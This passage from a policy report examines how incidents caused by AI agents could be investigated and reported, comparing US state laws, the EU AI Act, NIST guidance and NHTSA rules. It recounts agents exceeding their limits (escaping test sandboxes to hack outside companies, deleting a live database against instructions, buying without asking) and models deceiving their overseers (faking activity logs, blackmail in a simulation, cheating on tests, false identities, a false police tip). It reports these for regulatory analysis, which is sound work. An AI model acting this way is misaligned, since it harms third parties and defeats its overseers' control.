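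An agent can use a permitted tool for a purpose that isn't permitted. In an example from Eurasia Review, a company lets a purchasing agent compare offers but not place orders. The same login to a supplier's website often allows both. In the British test, the agents had internet access for an exercise, and one of them tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. The institute found that no harm had resulted.

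The agent went beyond its task, but the institute had also left the open internet accessible to it and designed an exercise that left room for such behaviour. The institute later described further network isolation and real-time monitoring. Ezell and colleagues count excessive access to tools as a cause of incidents in its own right, so an investigator should record both the agent's action and the institute's decision to leave the internet accessible.

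This gets harder when nobody has written the purpose down. A permission setting shows that the agent may log in to the supplier's site but seldom shows why. If the practice never recorded that the agent should only compare prices, the manager and the developer may later describe that limit differently, each to their own advantage.

### Incidents between systems

Sometimes harm comes from the way systems react to one another, even though each one works as its owner intended. The two best-documented examples involve programs that acted in real markets and were much simpler than today's agents.

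On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and then recovered in the Flash Crash. The Dow Jones index of large companies fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion of market value, according to CNNMoney (2010). Staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), jointly investigated the crash and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

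Investors were already nervous about European debt that day. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on a share index. They were worth about $4.1 billion, according to an extract from the findings on TraderPlanet. The company's program was set to account for 9% of trading volume, regardless of price or time. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly. Trading volume rose, so the program sold faster. Buyers became scarce, and the disruption spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from those of moments earlier, some at a penny or less and others as high as $100,000.

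The selling program had worked as configured. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". The trade publication WatersTechnology, in *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun*, interpreted the same report as tracing the crash to a single trade. Both readings have some support. The same fund company had once made a sale of similar size by combining manual trading with programs that also factored in price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, so the settings chosen in May mattered. But a calmer market could probably have absorbed the sale, and correcting one company's program would have left every other program ready to react in the same way.

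CFTC and SEC staff published preliminary findings within twelve days of the 2010 flash crash (Gensler and Schapiro, 2010, *Statement by CFTC Chairman Gensler and SEC Chairman Schapiro*) and a final report nearly five months after it. They could reconstruct the sequence of many firms' trades. However, no one holds a comparable record of interactions between agents from different developers. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators would need information about the whole system of interacting agents, which no single company can collect.

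The harm at German fuel stations was slower. Software that sets fuel prices automatically became widely available there in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied how it affected stations' profit margins. A 2020 working paper by Assad and her co-authors reported that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only where a station had local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it but rose by 28% if both did. A summary of the research from MSI (2024) gives a 30% rise in markets of two or three stations if all of them adopted it.

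Drivers paid more, but it is hard to identify a malfunction. An investigator who examined the software at one station would probably find that it set prices as advertised. The researchers found the effect only by comparing many local markets, which they could do because German fuel prices are public. They had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred which ones did from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. They knew of no direct evidence that any of the companies had behaved anticompetitively.

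### One system and one cause

Fernández Ashman and colleagues use both examples to criticise the European Commission's draft guidance. They argue that it assumes one system, one occurrence and a simple path from cause to harm, so it would miss harm that builds up over many events or arises between systems. They want the guidance to cover both kinds of harm explicitly.

Under the European Commission's draft guidance, an indirect link between an AI system and a harm is enough to require a report, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). If a system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, for example, the provider has to report it. The test for a direct link is whether the harm would have happened without the AI system.

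This test can handle two causes. In a town with two fuel stations, margins changed only when both adopted the software, so each station's program counts as a cause. The test works badly when many agents each contribute a little. If a hundred agents sell the same asset and the price collapses, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so no agent counts as a cause under the test, even though together they caused the collapse.

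The draft's description of incidents may be the larger obstacle. DLA Piper quotes it as describing them, in general, as unplanned deviations in a system's performance, but the fuel programs did not deviate from anything. The draft also excludes unexpected uses of a system, which could exclude the cyberattack carried out through Claude, regardless of how many occurrences it involved. So the critics are right that the guidance fits these cases poorly, although its treatment of causes is better than they suggest.

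The Commission still has time to change the guidance. Fernández Ashman and her co-authors expected it to become binding in August 2026, but *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists it as a draft. The page gives new starting dates for the reporting duty of 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

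### Where the contrast weakens

Driving is harder to investigate than the five points suggest. In the Autopilot case, traffic law did not settle how much a car should do to keep its driver watching the road, and some crashes left too little data to use. Tesla and Waymo both changed their software during the inquiries, so the cars on the road at the end differed somewhat from those that had prompted the inquiries.

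Some agents are easier to investigate than a car. Suppose the dental practice limits its agent to three suppliers' ordering systems, two products and £300 a month, and tells it to buy the cheapest gloves whenever stock falls below ten boxes. An investigator can describe everything this agent can do and check each order against the rule. The supplier's records show when the order arrived and who placed it, and the number of orders is a reasonable measure of exposure. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that the AI Act's accuracy requirements suit systems whose tasks are easy to specify.

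Giving an agent a narrow task does not by itself make its actions easier to investigate. The vending machine agent had a modest job, but it could negotiate with anyone who wrote to it, and employees talked it into discounts. Fixed tools and written limits help an investigator more than a short job description does. They also make the agent less useful, and a practice that has to specify every purchase could use ordinary software instead.

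### Classifying agents by autonomy

Interface proposes borrowing from British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the manufacturer or software developer, rather than the person in the driving seat, is criminally liable for the way the car drives while it is driving itself. For civil claims, an earlier act from 2018 has an insurer compensate the victim and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was responsible. Both acts rest on the idea that whoever controls the car should be liable for it.

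Interface applies this idea to agents using a five-level scale. An agent's level depends on how wide its functions are, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and how freely it can use outside tools. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision and the user carries most of the liability. At level 5, it acts with very little human involvement and the developer carries more of the liability. In the brief's summary, responsibility starts to move to developers at level 3, but in its detailed discussion, responsibility at that level stays with the user.

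The scale would fill some of the gaps. It would require someone to record how far an agent can reach, which is a start on describing its domain. It also holds the companies behind an agent jointly responsible, so a victim would not have to find out which of them made the mistake. But it was designed to allocate liability, and an investigator could learn very little from an agent's level about what the agent should have done or how many tasks it has run.

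An agent's level can also be hard to assign, as the egg purchase shows. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before it bought anything, which would put it around the middle of the scale, but it bought the eggs without asking. More of the liability falls on the journalist if the level depends on Operator's design, and more falls on OpenAI if it depends on how Operator behaved. An investigator would have to establish what the agent did before assigning the level, so they could not use the level to guide the investigation from the start.

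The scale also doesn't account for harm that arises when systems interact. Fuel-pricing software would probably rank low because it has one narrow function, yet two such programs can together raise prices for a whole town.

Interface's brief acknowledges several limits. Cars drive in a more bounded world than agents do, and autonomy is hard to measure. Users who expect the developer to pay might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly, so the brief would leave some liability with both. Self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads when the brief appeared in April 2025, so there was little evidence that the law worked.

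The most important difference may be that British law requires a self-driving car to be officially authorised before it goes on the road, so someone outside the company has already examined the car and accepted that it can drive itself. Agents have no comparable approval, so an agent's level would be little more than its developer's description. Registration could do some of what authorisation does for cars. In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation called for standard agent identifiers, registries of models and continuous monitoring in *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*. With an identifier, the supplier could trace an unwanted order to the dental practice, but the investigator would still have to find out what the manager had allowed the agent to buy.

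## Deciding which events must be reported

NHTSA's reporting trigger is easy to apply because anyone can tell whether an air bag went off. An agent's failure often leaves no such sign, so lawmakers have to decide whether companies must report harm, breaches of limits the operator set, or near misses. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), US states have mostly chosen harm and set the threshold so high that no agent breakout had clearly reached it by the end of November 2026.

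### Three kinds of trigger

A harm trigger applies once somebody has suffered a loss or an injury. If the dental practice's agent orders forty cases of gloves and the supplier charges the card, the loss is on the bank statement, and nobody needs to know the cause before reporting it. This trigger misses mistakes that someone catches in time and harm that nobody notices, as when a faulty agent rejects a job applicant. The number of reports depends on the minimum harm that must be reported. The OECD's definition has no minimum, so a duty based on it would cover even an unwanted $31 box of eggs. A minimum of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage would produce no reports in most years.

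A limit trigger applies when an agent does something its operator had ruled out, even if nobody is harmed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's testing. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised, so most harm triggers would not have applied.

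But a limit trigger misses harm that an agent causes while staying within its limits, such as the losses from the vending machine agent's discounts. It also gives operators a reason to set few limits. Four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October 2026. At that pace they would file about 90 reports a year, about 45 of them involving an outside party. TechRadar's writer counted more than 80 cases, which would mean at least 240 reports a year. All the disclosed cases arose in training or evaluation, and nobody has a good estimate for agents in everyday use.

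A near-miss trigger applies when something could have gone wrong but didn't, for example when the card's spending limit blocks the order for forty cases. Hoefer argues that a collection of such reports can show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. It is hard to decide how close a miss has to be. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If every attempt to cheat counted as a near miss, a single round of testing could produce more reports than a small office could read.

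Any of these triggers also needs a rule for counting incidents. During OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2026, about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Requiring 700 reports would make little sense, but a single report that left out the number of agents would omit one of the most worrying facts.

Near-miss reporting can be voluntary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident. It draws on nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and considers both voluntary reporting channels and thresholds for mandatory reporting.

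### The rules compared

California's SB 53 is the only one of three similar state laws already in force. Its reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, applies to frontier developers, companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Arnold and Llerena point out that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a reportable event the same way.

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025.

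| Rule and start date | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Testing and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, January 2026 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, police or another suitable authority | Covered, but deception does not count in a test designed to elicit it |
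| New York RAISE Act, 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Same definition | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315, probably 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Same definition | 72 hours; 24 hours in the most urgent cases | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | Same as California |
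| EU AI Act, Article 55, August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Not expressly addressed |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | Generally not; it covers systems on the EU market |
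| EU code of practice, August 2025 | Developers that sign it | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | Covers a model's entire lifecycle |

The states' definition of a *critical safety incident* has four parts:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
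- a catastrophic risk comes about, which the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill summarises as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three are harm triggers. The fourth is a limit trigger that also requires deception and catastrophic risk, and it excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit.

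The EU's definition of a *serious incident* is much broader. It covers events that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single serious injury qualifies, even if the agent deceived no one. But every part of the definition requires harm, so it excludes near misses.

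The online text of the EU AI Act's *Article 73* still gives a starting date of 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed the duty to the two later dates in the table. The Commission's guidelines on the duty are still a draft.

Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that many of the Illinois law's duties begin only in 2028. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, reports that most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. Fischer and Presta also give the beginning of 2027, so incident reporting is more likely to start then.

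None of the state laws requires a report from a deployer such as the dental practice. They don't require one from the company that built the purchasing product either, unless it also trained a frontier model. California encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving less powerful models.

### When the deadline starts

How soon a reporting deadline produces a report depends on when it starts as well as how long it is. New York allows 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, but the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer that investigates for a month before reaching that conclusion could still report on time. NHTSA's five-day deadline starts when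 a company receives any notice of a crash, even one it disputes, so it may produce a report sooner than New York's rule would.

Starting the reporting clock early still doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed the incident. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Hoefer recounts that the company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Even a duty to report within 24 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay of more than two months by only days.

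Companies could also ignore the duty. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. According to CNA, an Asian news outlet, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 1% of the maximum fine for a related series of violations under NHTSA's Order.

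### The US definitions of October 2026

The voluntary guidance that NIST and two US security agencies published on 16 October 2026 instead bases its definitions on the limits placed on agents. A *control incident* occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the task or keep it under human oversight. A *control near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

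These definitions do not require anyone to suffer harm, so they don't match the OECD's. If the dental practice's agent places an order nobody asked for and the manager cancels it in time, the OECD would call that a near miss. Under the US guidance it is probably a control incident, because the agent acted outside its task. If the card's limit blocks the order, the event is closer to a control near miss. An investigator who combines figures from the two systems could easily count the same event under different headings.

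The operator's limits can be implicit as well as explicit, according to National Law Review. That makes the definition useful for cases like Claude's blackmail in a simulated company, where no instruction had mentioned blackmail. It is less useful for the agent that kept returning gloves, because people disagree about whether the practice had implicitly forbidden the returns. People can also disagree about what counts as "significant".

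An action is *uninstructed* only if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. If the purchasing agent orders forty cases because it followed hidden instructions on a supplier's website, the order falls outside the definition. The agencies distinguish attacks on an AI system from cases where the system itself crosses a boundary. This distinction is useful because a developer who wants to know how often agents exceed their instructions would learn little from a total that also included successful attacks.

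TechRadar's writer objects that the exclusion leaves a blind spot for the organisations that agents break into. For them, a break-in is an intrusion whether or not a person told the agent to do it. And because it may take an investigation to tell an attack from a mistake, a company that takes the definition literally could spend weeks deciding whether the scheme covers the event.

The agencies partly address this by also asking companies to meet their existing duties to report cybersecurity incidents, which cover many attacks. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a similar division in its revised guidance on incident response, with one part for cybersecurity incidents and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. But a small practice tricked into buying gloves may not have any duty to report a cyberattack. Accepting both kinds of event through the same channel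 would be simpler.

### The Hugging Face incident under each rule

The Hugging Face incident arose during an internal OpenAI evaluation, when agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into another company's systems. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

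Nobody had been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth part of the state definition could apply. Arnold and Llerena analyzed that part in July. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability on set tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was that the deception show a materially increased catastrophic risk. They considered an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries far from the mass harm the law describes.

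In late August, after Snow had given his answer, METR supplied some of the missing evidence. It reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the case for deception considerably stronger. The condition about catastrophic risk could still exclude the incident, but the sequence illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main complaint that a developer has to know a good deal about an event before it can tell whether the law requires a report, even though the purpose of the report is to find out about the event.

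The New York and Illinois laws would probably give the same result because they use the same definition, though neither was in force at the time. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

In the EU, OpenAI notified the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an inquiry. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Fischer and Presta doubt that it meets the Act's definition of a serious incident, because it didn't injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. Commission guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

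Under the code of practice, a cyberattack by a signatory's model most naturally counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the signatory should report within five days. OpenAI has signed the code. Article 73 would not have applied even if it had been in force, because the agents were not a high-risk system on the EU market.

This was a control incident under the October guidance because OpenAI had told the agents to attack assigned targets inside an isolated environment, and they attacked a company outside it. But the guidance came out three months after the incident, and reporting under it is voluntary.

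### Unauthorised payments under each rule

Suppose a fault in the dental purchasing product makes the agents at 1,000 practices each pay a supplier £2,000 for stock that nobody approved. The product is on public sale and the practices use it every day. The losses total £2 million, and nobody is hurt.

None of the state laws would require a report. The agents have injured no one, the damage is a tiny fraction of $1 billion, and an ordinary purchasing error involves no deception. The company that sells the product may also not be a frontier developer.

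Article 73 would not apply, because the EU does not class ordering dental supplies as a high-risk use. Article 55 and the code of practice might apply if the fault lay in a general-purpose model and £2 million counted as serious harm to property. A loss of £2,000 would probably not count as serious by itself, so this depends on whether the regulator adds up the losses. If the fault lay in the scaffold, the company that trained the model may have had no part in the fault and might never hear about it.

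The October guidance fits this event well because its examples of control incidents include unauthorised financial transactions. It may also apply to deployers, but they are not its main audience, and a dental practice is unlikely to have read it. The payments would not be a control incident if hidden text on the supplier's website had caused them.

More general laws may help in some cases. As CNA explains, publicly traded US companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. All 50 states also require notice when certain personal data leak. A payment error of £2 million would probably not be material to a large company, and no personal data have leaked here. The 1,000 practices could each complain to the seller without any regulator receiving a report.

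NHTSA's Order, by contrast, requires the operator of an automated driving system to report a crash that likely caused more than $1,000 of property damage. If each of the 1,000 payments had instead been a crash that caused £2,000 of damage, the operator would have had to file 1,000 reports.

### The case for wider triggers

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, makes seven recommendations in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026. The first two are that mandatory reporting should include near misses and that it should cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent cases only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators, and other companies might not have disclosed them.

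Existing laws partly cover internal use. California's form must record whether an incident involved internal use, and large developers must send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from it. But the legislature's findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the effects of AI after deployment. The 2026 breakouts happened before deployment, with models that the public could not yet use and that sometimes had fewer safeguards. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, and they think the Hugging Face breach is unlikely to be an isolated event.

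They propose basing the reporting requirement on what the government would learn from a report. Companies would report events that were unexpected, that revealed advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or that exposed failures of safety or security. They would also have to report any event involving deception or loss of control, but an event could qualify without either. Since an event stops being informative once everyone understands it, they also want regulators to be able to adjust the list.

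A duty to report "unexpected" events would have covered Hugging Face, but the word is too vague for a legal duty. A company that knows its agents often overspend could argue that the next overspend was expected. A duty to report when an agent exceeds its limits is probably easier to enforce, because a regulator can compare the agent's actions with the operator's written rules.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants the state to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That closely matches OpenAI's own incident. Because the proposal includes conduct that "could" have these effects, it would cover some near misses, but it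 would not cover the visa applications, the false police tip or the unauthorised payments.

Congress was considering at least three relevant bills or proposals in the autumn:

- a bill requiring AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, which its sponsor presents as a way of catching problems early;
- a Senate bill giving large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents;
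- a Senate proposal to make companies take reasonable steps to prevent harm, under which the commerce secretary could demand evidence that they had done so.

CNA describes the first and third of these, and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions the second. The first would come closest to a federal limit trigger. Separately, the White House's task force on advanced AI declared in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, Hoefer reports, and put a Pentagon official in charge of designing the disclosure process. This declaration is weaker than a statute because it is unclear what would happen to a company that failed to disclose an incident.

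A federal rule could also replace California's in practice. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent, and developers could then follow that instead. This would spare them duplicate reports, and the wording of the federal definition would determine which events they had to report.

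Most of these proposals concern the companies that train the most capable models. Governments would learn much more from them about breakouts from laboratories, but little more about a purchasing agent that wastes its customers' money.

### The case against

Critics of wider reporting triggers worry about noise, the burden on companies, and whether anyone would read the reports. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In May 2026, NHTSA refused to collect reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies.

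The work of writing reports looks manageable. NHTSA's estimates for its crash reports work out at about 175 hours a year for each company. California's form requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A developer might easily spend longer deciding whether an event qualifies than filling in the form, in which case a broader but simpler trigger could save it some work. A full account of what hundreds of agents did would take far more work. Arnold and Llerena therefore suggest that companies send a brief notice first and the details later when quick reporting would interfere with containing an incident.

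Too many trivial reports would be a more serious problem. Even NHTSA left some high-priority issues waiting for more than eight months, and an agency that received thousands of trivial near misses could overlook the report that mattered. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the sorting of incident information as one of the choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years. It also recommends that the state ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. A regulator can do both only if it has enough staff to read the reports.

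A report may have little effect even if somebody reads it. California's office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. It may, but need not, pass reports to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state bodies. The reports are exempt from public records requests, though from January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. Arnold and Llerena warn that leaving reports with a state agency that has limited authority would bring most of the burdens of reporting and few of the benefits.

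Wider duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a developer has to report only what its own risk assessments uncover, it has a reason to do fewer assessments, so Arnold and Llerena want minimum standards for them. Similarly, a company with good monitoring will find more near misses than a careless one and could look worse as a result, much as Tesla's better data helped to raise its crash count. Hoefer adds that a candid report could help someone sue the company, which is why GovAI wants to test safe harbours.

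These objections are strongest against a duty to report every near miss separately. A company could send regular totals with a few detailed examples, which fits Arnold and Llerena's suggestion of periodic, combined and anonymised reports. The objections are much weaker against a duty to report whenever an agent crosses a limit and reaches an outside party. At the rate of developers' own disclosures, that duty would produce about 45 reports a year, few enough for even a small office to read each one.

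No comparable figure exists for agents in everyday use. NHTSA's $1,000 threshold would have covered the unauthorised dental payments, but it might also produce an unmanageable number of reports once millions of people let agents shop for them. A regulator could start by requiring the developer to report any fault that has caused unauthorised payments for, say, 100 or more customers. This rule would miss a large loss at a single practice, and the developer would have to know that the 100 complaints had the same cause.

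## Discovering incidents and getting them to a regulator

A legal duty to report an incident has no effect until someone notices the incident. In the best-documented cases of 2026, noticing took weeks or months, and the affected organisations mostly learned what had happened from the developer.

### Three intervals

Three intervals separate an agent's action from public knowledge of it. The first runs from the action until someone at the organisation responsible for the agent discovers it. The second runs from discovery until the organisation notifies the affected party or a regulator, and the third from notification to publication. Hoefer likewise finds at least three "clocks" in the Philadelphia case. Statutory deadlines mostly govern the second interval.

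The cases below all arose in testing or internal evaluation, not in public deployment.

| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to notification | Notification to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police by an Anthropic model | 72 days (18 July to 28 September) | 9 days (to 7 October) | 2 days (to 9 October) |
| Breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal by an OpenAI agent | At most 54 days (19 June to 12 August) | At least 29 days (to 10 September) | About two weeks (by 23 September) |
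| Intrusions at three companies by Google's Gemini | Two to three months (May to late July) | Probably days (July) | Nearly two months (to 18 September) |
| Intrusions at three organisations by Anthropic's Claude | Up to nearly four months (from April to 24 July) | 3 days (to 27 July) | 3 days (to 30 July) |

The Philadelphia tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had set to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the tip form and claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not sending a form. The dates in the table come from the police statement, as given in Hindustan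 Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic dates its notice to 8 October, after finishing its technical checks, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*.

The Medicare dates come from a timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent, which lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, failed to get non-public data from one health agency and then broke into a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs and had documented it by 12 August. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the date as 11 August, possibly because it uses American time.

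Most news reports give OpenAI's delay as 84 days, which is the count from 18 June, the American date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of OpenAI's email. Using the same country's dates for both events gives 83 days.

Gemini was doing a hacking exercise run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The exercise featured a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and the test machines had internet access by mistake. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. Irregular also told the three affected companies that month, according to BOL News' *Google Gemini hacks three companies during security test*, the only source that gives a date for that notice.

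These three developers took about equally long to notify victims, which is the delay that matters most to victims. The first notice came 81 days after the event in the Philadelphia case, 83 days in the Medicare case and probably two to three months in the Gemini case. TechRadar's opinion article on the October guidance makes Anthropic look quickest and Google slowest because the delays it lists end at different points: 72 days until Anthropic discovered the tip, 84 days until OpenAI notified Australia, and roughly four months until Google publicly confirmed the intrusions.

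The companies differ more in what they did once they knew. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Anthropic notified the victims of Claude's intrusions within three days of identifying them, although it had not managed to reach one of the three organisations when it published.

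Google confirmed the Gemini intrusions only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. It had thought they did not warrant public disclosure because they had done no harm, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* adds that Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers find security weaknesses and report them to the owner. The comparison is poor because a company that offers a bug bounty has invited people to look for weaknesses.

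Even harmless cases are worth publishing because a disclosure can lead other companies to find incidents of their own. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. That disclosure led Anthropic to start searching its own records two days later, and within another day it had found intrusions dating back to April. Publication can wait while a victim repairs a weakness that others could exploit, but that is not a reason to delay telling the victim. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that OpenAI puts cases affecting third parties on what it calls a "Slow Track" for publication.

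A notice also has to reach somebody who can act on it. OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tip-offs, which also received hoaxes and which Services Australia checked once a day. Staff found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and did not confirm the weakness until 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

Organisations can also lose evidence during such delays. According to a TechRadar article, organisations typically keep audit logs for 90 days. On that schedule, Services Australia would have had one week left to save its records of the breach when the email arrived.

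### Who is in a position to notice

The developer usually has the fullest record of what an agent read, wrote and did in its tests, but someone has to review that record to find incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which involved attacks on real systems. The company acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner. A later search, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, brought the number of incidents to four. In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic whether anyone had seen unexpected network traffic before 23 July, when its review began, and whether anyone had been responsible for reading the network logs.

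TechRadar's writer points out that a developer can see which tools an agent called, but only the deployer, the business using the agent, can see what those calls did. The developer of the dental practice's purchasing agent would see a successful order for forty cases of gloves, but only someone at the practice would know that nobody wanted them.

Users tend to notice damage to their own work. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a publicly available programming service, reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in its catalogue. Users are much less likely to notice harm to other people. When the practice's agent orders from three suppliers and returns two of the deliveries, the manager never sees the suppliers' shipping costs.

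An affected third party can see an effect without knowing that an agent caused it. The Philadelphia police received the false tip on the first night, but it was flagged as spam, and they learned its source only when Anthropic told them. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed Claude's intrusions. NHTSA learns a great deal about cars from victims' complaints because drivers know when their brakes have failed. A regulator for agents can expect fewer useful complaints from victims, at least about intrusions.

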